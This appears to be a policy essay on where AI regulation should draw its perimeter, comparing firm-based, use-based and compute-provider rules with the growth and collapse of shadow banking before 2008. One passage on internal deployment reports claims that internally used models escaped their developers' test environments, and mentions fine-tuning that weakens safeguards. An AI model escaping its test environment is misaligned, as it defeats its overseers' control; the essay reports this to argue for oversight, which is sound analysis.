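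The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer of a general-purpose model, for the downstream firm that adapts it, or for both. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. Next, the downstream firm decides how much to add, for instance by adapting the model to summarise doctors' notes. Finally, the two firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either walks away, neither earns anything.

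Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's model to a base camp from which the downstream firm climbs. If the law requires the downstream firm to meet a certain standard, the developer can save money by supplying a model that falls further below it, because the downstream firm will have to make up the difference before it can sell anything.

In the first version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues work this out for safety alone. In their example, revenue equals the product's final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends about 0.06, for a profit of about 0.19.

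Suppose the law requires the downstream firm to deliver at least 0.4. If the developer adds nothing, the downstream firm has to supply all 0.4. This costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so it stays in business. The developer also receives 0.20 and spends nothing, so its profit is slightly higher than before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

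The same formulas give these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the downstream firm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 from the downstream firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
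| 0.5 from the developer, 1.0 from the downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues call a rule "weak" if it requires no more safety than the firms would have provided anyway. When revenue is split equally, any downstream safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum below that range has no effect, while one above it makes the product safer until the cost drives the firms out of the market. The harmful range widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

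In the model, a rule on the developer alone never reduces safety. The developer may still resent the rule, since the developer pays for the improvement while the downstream firm's profit rises. Suitable rules on both can leave both better off, because each would willingly invest more if it were sure the other would too. But rules on both can also reduce safety if they apply mostly to the downstream firm.

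This argument assumes that buyers reward safety. If they paid only for performance, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule would have no investment to reduce. The assumption is plausible for a hospital that buys software for clinical notes, because errors would harm its own patients. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because most victims of an attack would not be the developer's customers. A downstream rule against that danger may be less likely to backfire, but only because the market gives developers so little reason to guard against it.

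The model also assumes that the downstream firm builds on whatever safety the developer provides. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open. Because the model contains only one developer, the downstream firm can't switch to a less regulated supplier. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how much work would move elsewhere if large developers faced strict duties. But it gives a separate reason to keep some duties on them, because a badly placed rule can reduce their safety effort even when no work moves.

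### A partial perimeter

Someone who wants to keep oversight on the largest developers can accept that some work will move elsewhere, because the case depends mainly on how much of the total risk those developers account for.

Suppose the largest developers cause 90 of every 100 units of expected harm, and oversight cuts that by a third, to 60. To cancel the benefit, the rules would have to quadruple the harm from everyone else, from 10 units to 40. If the largest developers cause only 50 of the 100 units, the same oversight saves about 17, and the rules would cancel the benefit by increasing the harm from everyone else by a third. Only increases caused by the rules count.

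Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is strongest when only a few companies have the most dangerous capabilities. As those capabilities spread, less migration to developers outside the rules is enough to weaken oversight of the largest ones. Regulators may not notice the change if they collect information only from the companies they oversee, much as officials before 2008 lacked data on shadow banks.

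## The case for following activities and dependencies instead of firms

Developers outside the regulatory perimeter usually rent chips from cloud companies, adapt models that somebody else trained and sell through other companies' platforms. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe similar dependencies across the whole industry, where developers train models on cloud infrastructure with data from the web and data brokers, and people reach those models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. They write that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary today but can't deal with the wider problems of those markets.

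Shadow banking conduits relied on the banks that sponsored them, and many nonbank lenders now borrow from banks. A supervisor who follows these connections can learn about firms that no law names. Anyone who doubts that rules for only the largest AI developers will keep covering the main risks may therefore prefer duties on particular uses of AI, or on the suppliers that small developers can't do without. The same reasoning supports overseeing models that large developers use internally but haven't released.

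### Rules on uses

Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who does a certain thing, whatever kind of firm they are. If a law sets conditions for using AI to screen job applicants, an employer can't avoid those conditions by switching from a frontier developer's model to a small laboratory's, because they apply to the screening. Nobody has to count the operations used to train the model to decide whether the law applies.

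Texas legislators considered a broad law of this kind. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. According to *Texas Moves to Regulate AI*, it would have covered any company that developed, distributed or deployed an AI system while doing business in Texas, wherever it was headquartered. Its duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which bear on important decisions in areas such as education, employment and health care. The bill would have applied regardless of model size, with a modest exemption only for independent small businesses based in Texas.

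The bill would have required a lot of paperwork. According to a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, developers would have had to write a report on each high-risk model, and deployers (the companies that put a system to use) would have had to write an impact assessment for each separate use. Both would have needed a firm-wide risk-management policy. Fortune (2025) reports that deployers would have had to repeat each assessment every year, and within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification" to the system. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating by firm, objected that frontier models change in this way almost monthly, and that companies would be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly".

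Suppose 1,000 companies each use AI for five covered purposes, and the underlying model changes every month. Even if each company assessed the changes only once a quarter, it would write 20 assessments a year, and the companies together would write 20,000. The American rules on frontier developers concern five to ten firms. The figure of 20,000 assumes Ball was right that routine updates would count as substantial, but even if he was wrong, the bill would have burdened far more people than a frontier law does.

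HB 1709 did not advance in its original form, and FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, lists no action on it after the filing. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0* attributes its replacement to pressure from the technology lobby. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the act the governor signed lets companies fix a violation before they pay a penalty and doesn't let private individuals sue. Much of the burden in the first bill therefore came from drafting choices. A legislature can prohibit a harmful use of AI without requiring every hospital and employer to document the harmless ones.

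A more serious weakness of rules on uses is that they may miss the worst dangers. A person who adapts a model to help make a weapon won't file an impact assessment. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own research may never make a decision about anybody's job or medical treatment, so a law like HB 1709 would give officials no reason to look at it. Rules on uses work best on businesses with customers and a public address, and these are seldom the developers who worry people most. Laufer and colleagues also used game theory to show that a law that sets a minimum only for the firm deploying a model can lead the model's developer to do less.

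### Duties on the companies that supply computing

Almost every developer needs many chips, and most small developers rent them. Governments could give cloud companies duties like those banks have towards depositors. A provider would verify the identity of anyone who rented more than a certain amount of computing, record how many chips the customer used and for how long, and report to the government once the total was enough for a large training run. Officials could then ask an unfamiliar customer what it was training, possibly months before any release. Under a spending trigger, by contrast, officials may have to wait for the developer to come forward.

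The size of the order determines whether this would work. By Appenzeller's figure for an H100 chip, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 2,900 chips at full speed, and more in practice because chips in a large cluster don't run at full speed the whole time. A provider would surely notice that customer. But fine-tuning that model, at less than 1% of the original computation, would take fewer than 29 chips for the same 100 days. Orders of that size are routine, so a rule requiring reports on them would also cover huge numbers of customers doing nothing dangerous.

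A customer could also divide a large order among several cloud companies so that none of them saw enough to report. To catch this, one office would have to receive all the reports and add them up. It would also have to count related customers together, which brings back the problem of companies that split themselves to stay under a threshold.

### Thomas's design for a supervised industry body

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) proposes that computing companies help fund oversight and refuse to host models that haven't passed safety tests. He describes a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency. Congress has used this arrangement for securities brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Membership is compulsory, the industry funds the body, and the agency can veto its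 actions.

Thomas would begin with large developers. Any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. He says only a handful of models on the market meet that test. The supervising agency could also designate a company that had clearly organized itself to avoid the threshold. The agency, rather than the members, would update the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

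The levy would also raise money from companies that are not members of the body. The body would charge compute providers a percentage of spending on computing, within limits set by Congress, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. If the body employed 200 engineers at $1 million each, Thomas's rough estimate of what they cost, a charge of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would pay for them. A company that ran a Chinese open-weight model in an American data centre would contribute, although the model's developer was not a member and might not know the company existed. Thomas adds that no single developer could then threaten the body's budget.

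The levy would raise money but wouldn't show what customers were doing. Thomas doesn't propose that providers check their customers or report large training runs. However, officials would need to know how much computing each provider sold in order to collect the levy, and they could build such reports on those records. He also doesn't explain whether a developer that runs models in its own data centres would count as a provider. If it didn't, the largest developers could avoid part of the charge by renting less, while smaller ones would pay it in full.

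For open-weight models, Thomas proposes a registry. The supervising agency would test a model at public expense and list it if it passed. If it failed, anyone who wanted it listed could suggest a fix and pay for another test. Companies in the United States could deploy only listed models, and each would have to attest, under penalty, that it hadn't fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Thomas puts the duty on deployers because a developer that gives its model away, perhaps from another country, has no reason to comply. Each deployer's costs would be far lower than under HB 1709, since thousands of companies could rely on one test.

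Similarly, cloud companies and resellers couldn't offer a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified the American version. Thomas admits that no blocking technique will stop a determined user. He expects the rules to cover companies better than individuals, and thinks this is acceptable because companies account for most of the use and much of the risk. He is probably right about the amount of use, but when the fear is that someone will build a weapon, one private user with a downloaded model could matter more than ten thousand companies. Neither the registry nor the levy would affect someone who ran the model on a computer at home.

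### Whether an industry body can replace public rules

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulatory bodies should have only a narrow role, as one part of AI regulation and never all of it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he warns against entrenching a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

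Ramzanali and Lenhart's account of FINRA's history supports him. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and builds on nearly a century of federal securities regulation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart also quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight. A similar body for AI, without such laws or an agency overseeing it, would presumably do worse.

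Thomas wants the industry to govern itself under public supervision. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Every rule would need the supervising agency's approval. The agency could write its own rules if the body missed a deadline or produced something inadequate, and it could punish developers directly. He and Steele largely agree that a public authority must be able to overrule the industry.

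Thomas's plan is weaker on the underlying law. He wants Congress to create the supervising agency, make membership compulsory, give the body's rules legal force and exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. He leaves the safety standards mostly to the body. Securities brokers would still be bound by federal law if FINRA wrote poor rules, but no comparable federal statute covers AI developers. Until Congress writes some minimum standards, Steele's objection applies to much of the plan.

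Established developers could also use a body like this against competitors, since strict conditions on open-weight models would help companies that sell closed ones. Thomas guards against this by having the supervising agency set the open-weight rules, but he acknowledges that any agency will now be under political control because the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

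### Models used before release or without it

Like AIG, a large developer can do some of its riskiest work with little oversight, and that work can involve models it never sells. Kwon and Casper explain that the same model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, partly because staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a company would let a public chatbot do on its servers.

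Developers have strong reasons to use models in this way. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it claimed to have done so, with a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' test environments as evidence that the risks are real.

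As of January 2026, the rules that Kwon and Casper studied were often unclear about whether they covered internal models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could have dozens of researchers relying on a model every day and say it was still testing the model.

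Even when the rules clearly apply, they tend to be designed for a finished product that can be assessed once, whereas internal systems keep changing. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, but the developer itself judges whether it has those grounds. Kwon and Casper describe a similar weakness in the American state laws. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to report. The states require quarterly confidential summaries of internal risks, but not the test results behind them.

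Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and they would see no sign of a model used only inside a company. The bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only when the developer gave someone outside the company access. New York partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to register every two years, but the register lists companies, not their internal models. California has no register, though it protects employees who report dangers, which New York's act does not.

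These findings come from reading legal texts, so they don't show that any company has hidden a dangerous model. European law may also cover more than it first appears to, since Kwon and Casper think that most internal models would fall under the AI Act once the developer built them into a working system. Their analysis still complicates Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a firm-based law covers every model for as long as it covers the company, because officials may know nothing about a model that the law covers.

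Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide when duties begin. A law could base them on what the model does, such as whether the company depends on it or whether it has access to sensitive systems. This test would closely track the actual danger, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A law could instead set a threshold for the total computation used to run the model, which is easier to verify but could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's records could help officials verify the total.

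Thomas would require internal models to pass the same kind of safety tests as public ones before deployment. That would close much of the legal gap, but his rule depends on deployment happening at an identifiable moment. As Kwon and Casper point out, a model can gradually change from an experiment into a tool that everyone relies on without anyone deciding to deploy it.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

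Oversight through a shared input works only while the input is scarce and few companies supply it. If three cloud companies provide 95% of the computing for large training runs, officials can get to know all three, and a customer who dislikes being checked has almost nowhere else to go. If the three provide only half and 300 small companies provide the rest, officials have to inspect a hundred times as many firms to see everything, and a customer can look for the least careful supplier.

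Duties on cloud companies also have a perimeter, so Goodhart's argument applies to them too. A strict rule would raise costs or cause delays at covered providers, which would push some customers to foreign providers or encourage developers to buy their own chips. Moving work that runs on thousands of chips is much harder than borrowing from a different lender, so the approach has some strength against large training runs but little against fine-tuning.

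How long a dependency lasts also matters. A conduit had to renew its short-term debt every few weeks or months, so it kept needing its sponsor's promise of support, whereas some AI developers need their suppliers only once.

| What the outside developer or user needs | Who could have duties | How long the need lasts | How to avoid the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips for training | Cloud company | Until training ends | Split the order, buy chips or go abroad |
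| Rented chips for running a model | Cloud company | As long as the model runs there | Run it on privately owned hardware |
| Access to a closed model | Its developer or a reseller | As long as the customer uses it | Train a smaller model on its output |
| An open-weight model | Website that hosts the download; company that deploys it | Until the download finishes | Keep a private copy |

A cloud company can cut off a customer that misuses a model running on its machines, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Oversight through suppliers therefore gives the most control over businesses that serve many users from rented data centres, and the least over small groups with private copies of a model, which are also the hardest to see.

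Wide coverage would also strain supervisors. If cloud companies filed 10,000 customer reports a year and each took a working day to examine, the agency would need about 50 full-time staff for that job, in addition to those inspecting laboratories and asking about internal models. Without new hires, it would have to take those people away from overseeing the largest developers. Sector regulators could help oversee how AI is used, since an official who already inspects a bank can also ask about its lending software. But they would be little help in judging whether an unknown customer's training run was dangerous, which requires the expensive engineers Thomas wants to hire. Officials could keep the number of reports manageable by requiring them only for larger orders, but that would give developers another threshold to stay below.

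## How shadow banking grew before 2008 and how it failed

From the 1970s onwards, American savers moved cash out of banks and into funds that paid more, while banks moved loans off their balance sheets and into vehicles that needed less capital. The period is a natural test of Goodhart's argument that effective regulation drives business outside the regulated sector. Regulation caused some of shadow banking's growth, but investors also wanted something that banks couldn't offer, and several laws and exemptions helped shadow banks directly.

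### Regulation Q and the money-market funds

Regulation Q limited the interest that American banks could pay on deposits. The limit mattered little while market interest rates were low, but in the late 1970s those rates rose well above it. If the limit was 5% and Treasury bills paid 10%, a saver with $10,000 in the bank earned $500 a year and gave up another $500. A money-market fund could pool savers' cash, buy the bills and pass on nearly all the interest.

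*Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) puts the funds' assets at about $4 billion in the late 1970s, $76.4 billion in 1980, $1.8 trillion by 2000 and $3.8 trillion at their peak in 2008.

The early growth fits Goodhart's argument well, since the rule made bank deposits a worse product and customers left. The later growth fits less well. From December 1982, banks could offer a new kind of account with no cap on interest, which attracted $300 billion in three months. If the cap had been the funds' only advantage, they should have stopped growing around then, but their assets in 2008 were about 50 times their 1980 level. Banks still couldn't pay interest on business checking accounts, however, and by 2006 the funds managed 24% of American businesses' short-term assets.

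Money-market funds could also appear safe more cheaply than banks. A bank pays for deposit insurance and passes the cost on to its depositors. A money-market fund aimed to keep each share worth exactly $1, and almost every fund succeeded for decades, so investors came to treat shares as if the government had insured them. Gorton and Metrick point out that this implied promise cost the funds nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulated the funds and restricted them to high-quality debt, but they had no insurance and no capital requirement like a bank's.

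An AI rule would resemble Regulation Q if it made a large developer's product noticeably worse for customers, for instance by requiring the developer to refuse requests that a smaller competitor would accept. The history of the funds also suggests that repealing a rule may not bring customers back once they have found a substitute they like.

### How a bank could lend through a conduit

Banks lost customers to the money-market funds, but they also learned to use the funds as a source of money. They did this through conduits, which Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe in detail. A typical arrangement went like this:

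1. A bank set up a conduit as a separate legal vehicle and managed it.
2. The conduit bought loans or securities, from the bank or from others, that borrowers would repay over three to five years.
3. To pay for them, the conduit sold commercial paper backed by those assets. The paper fell due within about 30 days, and money-market funds were the main buyers.
4. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper and used the proceeds to repay the old.
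5. The bank promised to buy the maturing paper at face value if nobody else would.

The bank's promise in the last step took the place of deposit insurance, and its wording determined how much capital the bank needed. Suppose the conduit held $1 billion of loans and the normal capital requirement was 8%. The bank would have needed $80 million of capital if it had kept the loans itself or given a "credit guarantee", which obliged it to repay investors whatever happened to the loans. But American regulators required no capital for a "liquidity guarantee", which in theory covered only a temporary shortage of buyers, until 2004, when they began requiring a tenth of the normal amount, or $8 million.

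A liquidity guarantee lapsed if the conduit's assets went into default, so formally it didn't protect investors against bad loans. Banks avoided this limit by defining default with measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments. An investor who heard bad news could wait the few days or weeks until the commercial paper matured and be repaid before the guarantee lapsed. The bank carried almost the same risk as before but held only a small fraction of the capital against it.

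The energy company Enron had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, and after it went bankrupt in 2001 the American accounting standards board moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets. The final rule made an exception if the bank sold the conduit's "expected loss" to someone else. The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default happens, and it was very small because highly rated assets had seldom defaulted. One industry group estimated that the notes banks sold to transfer it were worth about 0.1% of a conduit's assets, or $1 million for a $1 billion conduit. The bank still bore the risk of rare, enormous losses. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

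### How much the capital rules mattered

Acharya and colleagues estimate what a conduit was worth to its bank. Equity costs a bank perhaps five percentage points more than short-term debt, so avoiding $80 million of capital on each $1 billion of assets saved about $4 million a year. Few banks disclosed what they earned from conduits, but Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon both reported fees of about 0.1% of the amount they had committed, or $1 million on $1 billion. With a full capital requirement, the bank would therefore have lost about $3 million a year on each $1 billion. The estimate is rough and leaves out the conduits' costs, which would have made the loss larger.

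For a broader test, the economists collected reports on all 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the amount of US Treasury bills outstanding. Commercial banks, which had the strictest capital requirements in finance, sponsored about three quarters of it.

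The timing also suggests that the rules drove the growth. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting board began its review, and stayed flat for about three years. In July 2004 four federal agencies permanently exempted conduit assets from the ordinary capital calculation. The market then grew quickly again, and paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from about $500 billion that September to about $900 billion in July 2007. Structured-finance companies and mortgage lenders, which had less to gain from the exemption, did not sharply increase their use of these guarantees.

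Regulators in Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for a conduit's assets as for assets of their own, and Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are limited evidence that the rule kept banks out, but there is no other obvious reason for them to avoid a business so popular in neighbouring countries.

Banks with less equity relative to their assets used conduits more. Among 126 large American and European banks, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in a bank's ratio of equity to assets went with a fall of about 10 points in its ratio of liquidity-guaranteed paper to equity, which averaged about 25%. The economists found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which saved no capital, and no reliable link between liquidity-guaranteed paper and the official capital ratio that supervisors watched. They had expected that link to be weak because banks were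 using the conduits to keep the official ratio up.

None of this measures how many conduits banks would have created under different rules. In a discussion-paper version of their article, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for setting up conduits, but in the published version they called it "an important motive". The more cautious wording seems right for the market as a whole, though the fee figures suggest few liquidity-guaranteed conduits would have made sense without the capital saving.

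The banks' supervisors knew about the conduits, considered a much higher capital charge and decided against it. This supports Fein's view that regulators helped to build shadow banking. For AI, migration can likewise depend as much on a law's exemptions as on its duties. If a law covers models that a developer releases but exempts those it uses for research, the developer has an incentive to define research broadly.

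### Investors who wanted something like a deposit

The capital rules explain why banks wanted to create this paper. Gorton and Metrick put much weight on why investors wanted to buy it. Before the crisis, deposit insurance covered $100,000 per account, so a pension fund with $50 million in cash would have needed 500 insured accounts to protect all of it, which was impractical. Such investors wanted to earn interest, get their money back at short notice and take almost no risk.

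In five large economies, the median ratio of institutional investors' assets to national output more than tripled between 1980 and 2007. In 2003 these investors managed $47 trillion worldwide, nearly as much as the $49 trillion of assets at commercial banks. There weren't enough Treasury bills to meet their demand, so financial firms created substitutes by pooling loans and selling the safest claims on the pool.

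Congress helped shadow banking grow by changing bankruptcy law. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors usually have to wait for a court to divide up what is left. From 1984, repo lenders, who make short-term loans against securities, could sell the securities at once if they were Treasuries. In 2005 Congress extended this right to loans against any stock or bond, which made mortgage-backed bonds far more useful as collateral. Gorton and Metrick think the law was largely a response to demand, and that without it the market would have found another, probably less efficient, substitute for an insured deposit.

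The federal government had also built part of the system. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) traces its origins to the government-sponsored mortgage agencies, beginning with the Federal Home Loan Banks in 1932 and Fannie Mae in 1938. These agencies showed private firms how to buy loans from the original lender, package them and fund them from bond markets instead of deposits. Investors assumed that taxpayers would cover the agencies' debts, though there was no legal guarantee.

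The two explanations are compatible. Pension funds and other investors would have wanted safe short-term assets under any capital rules, and banks could have met some of that demand by selling paper backed by a full credit guarantee. Only about 13% of conduit paper had one at the start of 2007, while 61% had a liquidity guarantee. Investors seem to have cared little which guarantee they got, as long as they were repaid. Demand therefore explains much of the money banks raised, and the capital rules explain much of how they raised it.

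Shadow banking's growth alone can't show whether rules or customers' wishes caused it, and the same is true of growth among small AI developers. The conduit study could separate the two causes only because the rules changed on known dates, differed between countries and treated two nearly identical guarantees differently.

### Larger than the banks, by one measure

Pozsar and colleagues estimated the liabilities of shadow banking at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The larger figure counts some money more than once, so the comparison does not prove that the shadow system had outgrown the regulated one, although people often cite it as proof.

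The gross measure of shadow banking can count the same loan several times. For example, a lender makes a $100 home loan and sells it to a vehicle that issues $100 of bonds. A conduit issues $100 of commercial paper to buy the bonds, and a money-market fund buys the paper with $100 from its own investors. The measure adds the bonds, the paper and the fund shares to get $300, although the homebuyer borrowed only $100. Pozsar and colleagues also calculate a net figure that removes some of this double counting, but they warn that neither figure is a good measure of how much credit the sector supplied to the economy.

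The $22 trillion also includes the bonds of Fannie Mae and its sister agency Freddie Mac, whose special position had little to do with banks escaping supervision. Ordinary banks and insurers held or had guaranteed many of the assets. Pozsar and colleagues found the two systems so hard to separate that they classified financial instruments rather than institutions as "shadow" or "traditional".

One part of the system has been called the "internal" shadow banking subsystem because the largest banking groups ran it. A group made loans through a bank or finance-company subsidiary. Its broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities, collected the loans in a conduit and packaged them into bonds. Its asset-management subsidiary ran a vehicle that funded the safest pieces. Only the bank subsidiary had deposit insurance and access to the Federal Reserve, and it often supported the other parts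 with loans or guarantees. A supervisor who looked only at the bank's balance sheet would have missed most of this activity.

### August 2007: the conduits

American mortgage defaults rose throughout 2007. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them fairly. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate.

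Many investors refused to lend at any price. They withdrew their money as their paper matured, and by December the market had shrunk from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Those who stayed lent for shorter periods, and the average time to maturity fell from 32 days to 15. The conduits couldn't sell their assets quickly at a decent price, so they turned to the banks that had promised to help.

What happened to investors depended on the type of promise. Besides credit and liquidity guarantees, some conduits used "extendible notes", which let them postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days. By then the assets might be in default and the guarantee worthless. Others were structured investment vehicles, which also sold longer-term debt with no guarantee. Acharya and colleagues followed all four types to the end of 2008:

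| Type of guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that defaulted by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Investors got all their money back on 97.5% of the paper, and the sponsors took nearly all the losses. If the conduits' assets lost 5% of their value, the sponsors lost about $68 billion and outside investors less than $2 billion. If they lost 15%, the figures were about $204 billion and $5 billion. The economists assumed these percentages because nobody published the actual losses, and they call the totals only suggestive. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain because it comes from records of which conduits repaid.

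Between 8 and 10 August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity fell by about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits. At the start of the year, Citigroup had sponsored $93 billion of conduit paper against $91 billion of regulatory capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro $69 billion against $31 billion.

On paper, these loans had moved outside bank regulation, but most of the risk stayed with banks that supervisors already visited. To deal with that risk, supervisors needed to ask the banks what they had promised to pay for and make them hold capital against those promises, as Spain and Portugal did. They didn't need to find unknown lenders. Similarly, an official who oversees a large AI developer could ask which outside laboratories it funds, supplies with models or has agreed to buy from.

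But the comparison is weaker on who bears the harm. Contracts made banks cover their conduits' losses, which gave the banks at least some reason to check what the conduits bought. A large developer might bear little of the harm from a dangerous model it paid another laboratory to build.

### The run on repo

Big investors supplied short-term money to investment banks as well as conduits. The banks borrowed it through sale and repurchase agreements, or repos, which funded nearly half of the assets of the major investment banks.

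A repo is a loan in the form of a sale. The borrower sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. If the borrower fails to buy the bond back, the lender can keep or sell it. As a precaution, the lender usually pays less than the bond is worth, and traders call the gap a haircut. If a lender pays $80 for a bond worth $100, the haircut is 20%.

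Suppose an investment bank owns $100 million of bonds and has borrowed their full value overnight, with no haircut. The next morning its lenders demand a 20% haircut, so they will lend only $80 million and the bank has to find the other $20 million. It probably sells bonds. If other banks are doing the same, the price drops and the lenders become more nervous. If the original bonds are now worth $90 million and the haircut rises to 30%, the bank can borrow only $63 million against them. It has lost 37% of its funding in a run by lenders rather than depositors.

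Gorton and Metrick (2012) argue in *Securitized banking and the run on repo* that this happened across the whole market. They found that the average haircut on nine types of collateral, excluding Treasury securities, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Lenders stopped accepting some types altogether. In a $10 trillion market, even a 20% haircut would leave borrowers $2 trillion short, far more than they could raise by selling new shares or bonds.

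Gorton and Metrick also tried to explain why the trouble spread to bonds unrelated to risky mortgages. Using prices for 392 securities and related assets, they found that these bonds lost value in step with a measure of the banks' own credit risk, and much less in step with the mortgage market. In their account, lenders feared that a bank would fail and leave them selling its bonds in a falling market. Gorton and Metrick claim only a correlation, because they had no full model of the repo market to establish causes.

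Others doubt that repo was so central. ICMA, a trade body for the bond and repo markets, says that Gorton and Metrick's model has "fundamental flaws" in its calibration. ICMA has an interest in the matter, since their work encouraged proposals for mandatory minimum haircuts. But the 50% figure does call for caution, because it gives each type of collateral the same weight however much borrowing it supported. Large haircuts on rarely used bonds could raise the average a lot even if most borrowers faced much smaller ones.

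The larger difficulty is that a haircut is a loan term and doesn't measure how much money leaves in a run. In *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) acknowledge that economists had not settled the role of repo runs because they lacked detailed data on quantities. They instead examined the collateral that borrowers brought to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes, and found that the size of the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely borrowers were to bring it. This is good evidence that haircuts caused difficulty, though it doesn't settle how much of the crisis they explain.

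Officials at the time knew even less about the repo market, which may have started the worldwide crisis. The Federal Reserve collected figures from only 18 large dealers, which reported $4.5 trillion of repo financing in March 2008. Another estimate put the American market at more than $10 trillion, including some double counting, so its size was uncertain by trillions of dollars.

The borrowers, however, were already well known to officials. Bear Stearns came close to failing in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The Securities and Exchange Commission had supervised both parent companies under its voluntary scheme, but officials needed legal power over each whole company and daily figures on what it owed.

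### September 2008: the Reserve Primary Fund and the rescue

Lehman's bankruptcy hit the money-market funds the next day. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, just over 1% of its assets. But investors were already withdrawing, and a fund that promises $1 a share has no capital to absorb a loss of that size. On 16 September it cut the value of its shares to 97 cents.

These investors thought their shares were as good as cash. A loss of three cents, which would hardly trouble someone who owned ordinary shares, showed them they were wrong. Investors in similar funds could still get a full dollar per share if they left before their fund admitted a loss. Between September and December, investors withdrew a net $234 billion from funds that mainly held private debt and put a net $489 billion into funds that mainly held Treasury debt. The money stayed in money-market funds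 but stopped financing the banks and companies that had relied on it.

By then the private guarantees behind the system had lost their value. Commercial banks and insurers had guaranteed shadow banks against losses, thinking that those losses would seldom happen together. Pozsar and colleagues write that rating agencies, investors and regulators all underestimated how closely the prices of different assets would move in a crisis. Guarantors had therefore charged too little and set aside too little capital. Once people doubted the guarantors, they doubted everything those guarantors had backed, sometimes without good reason.

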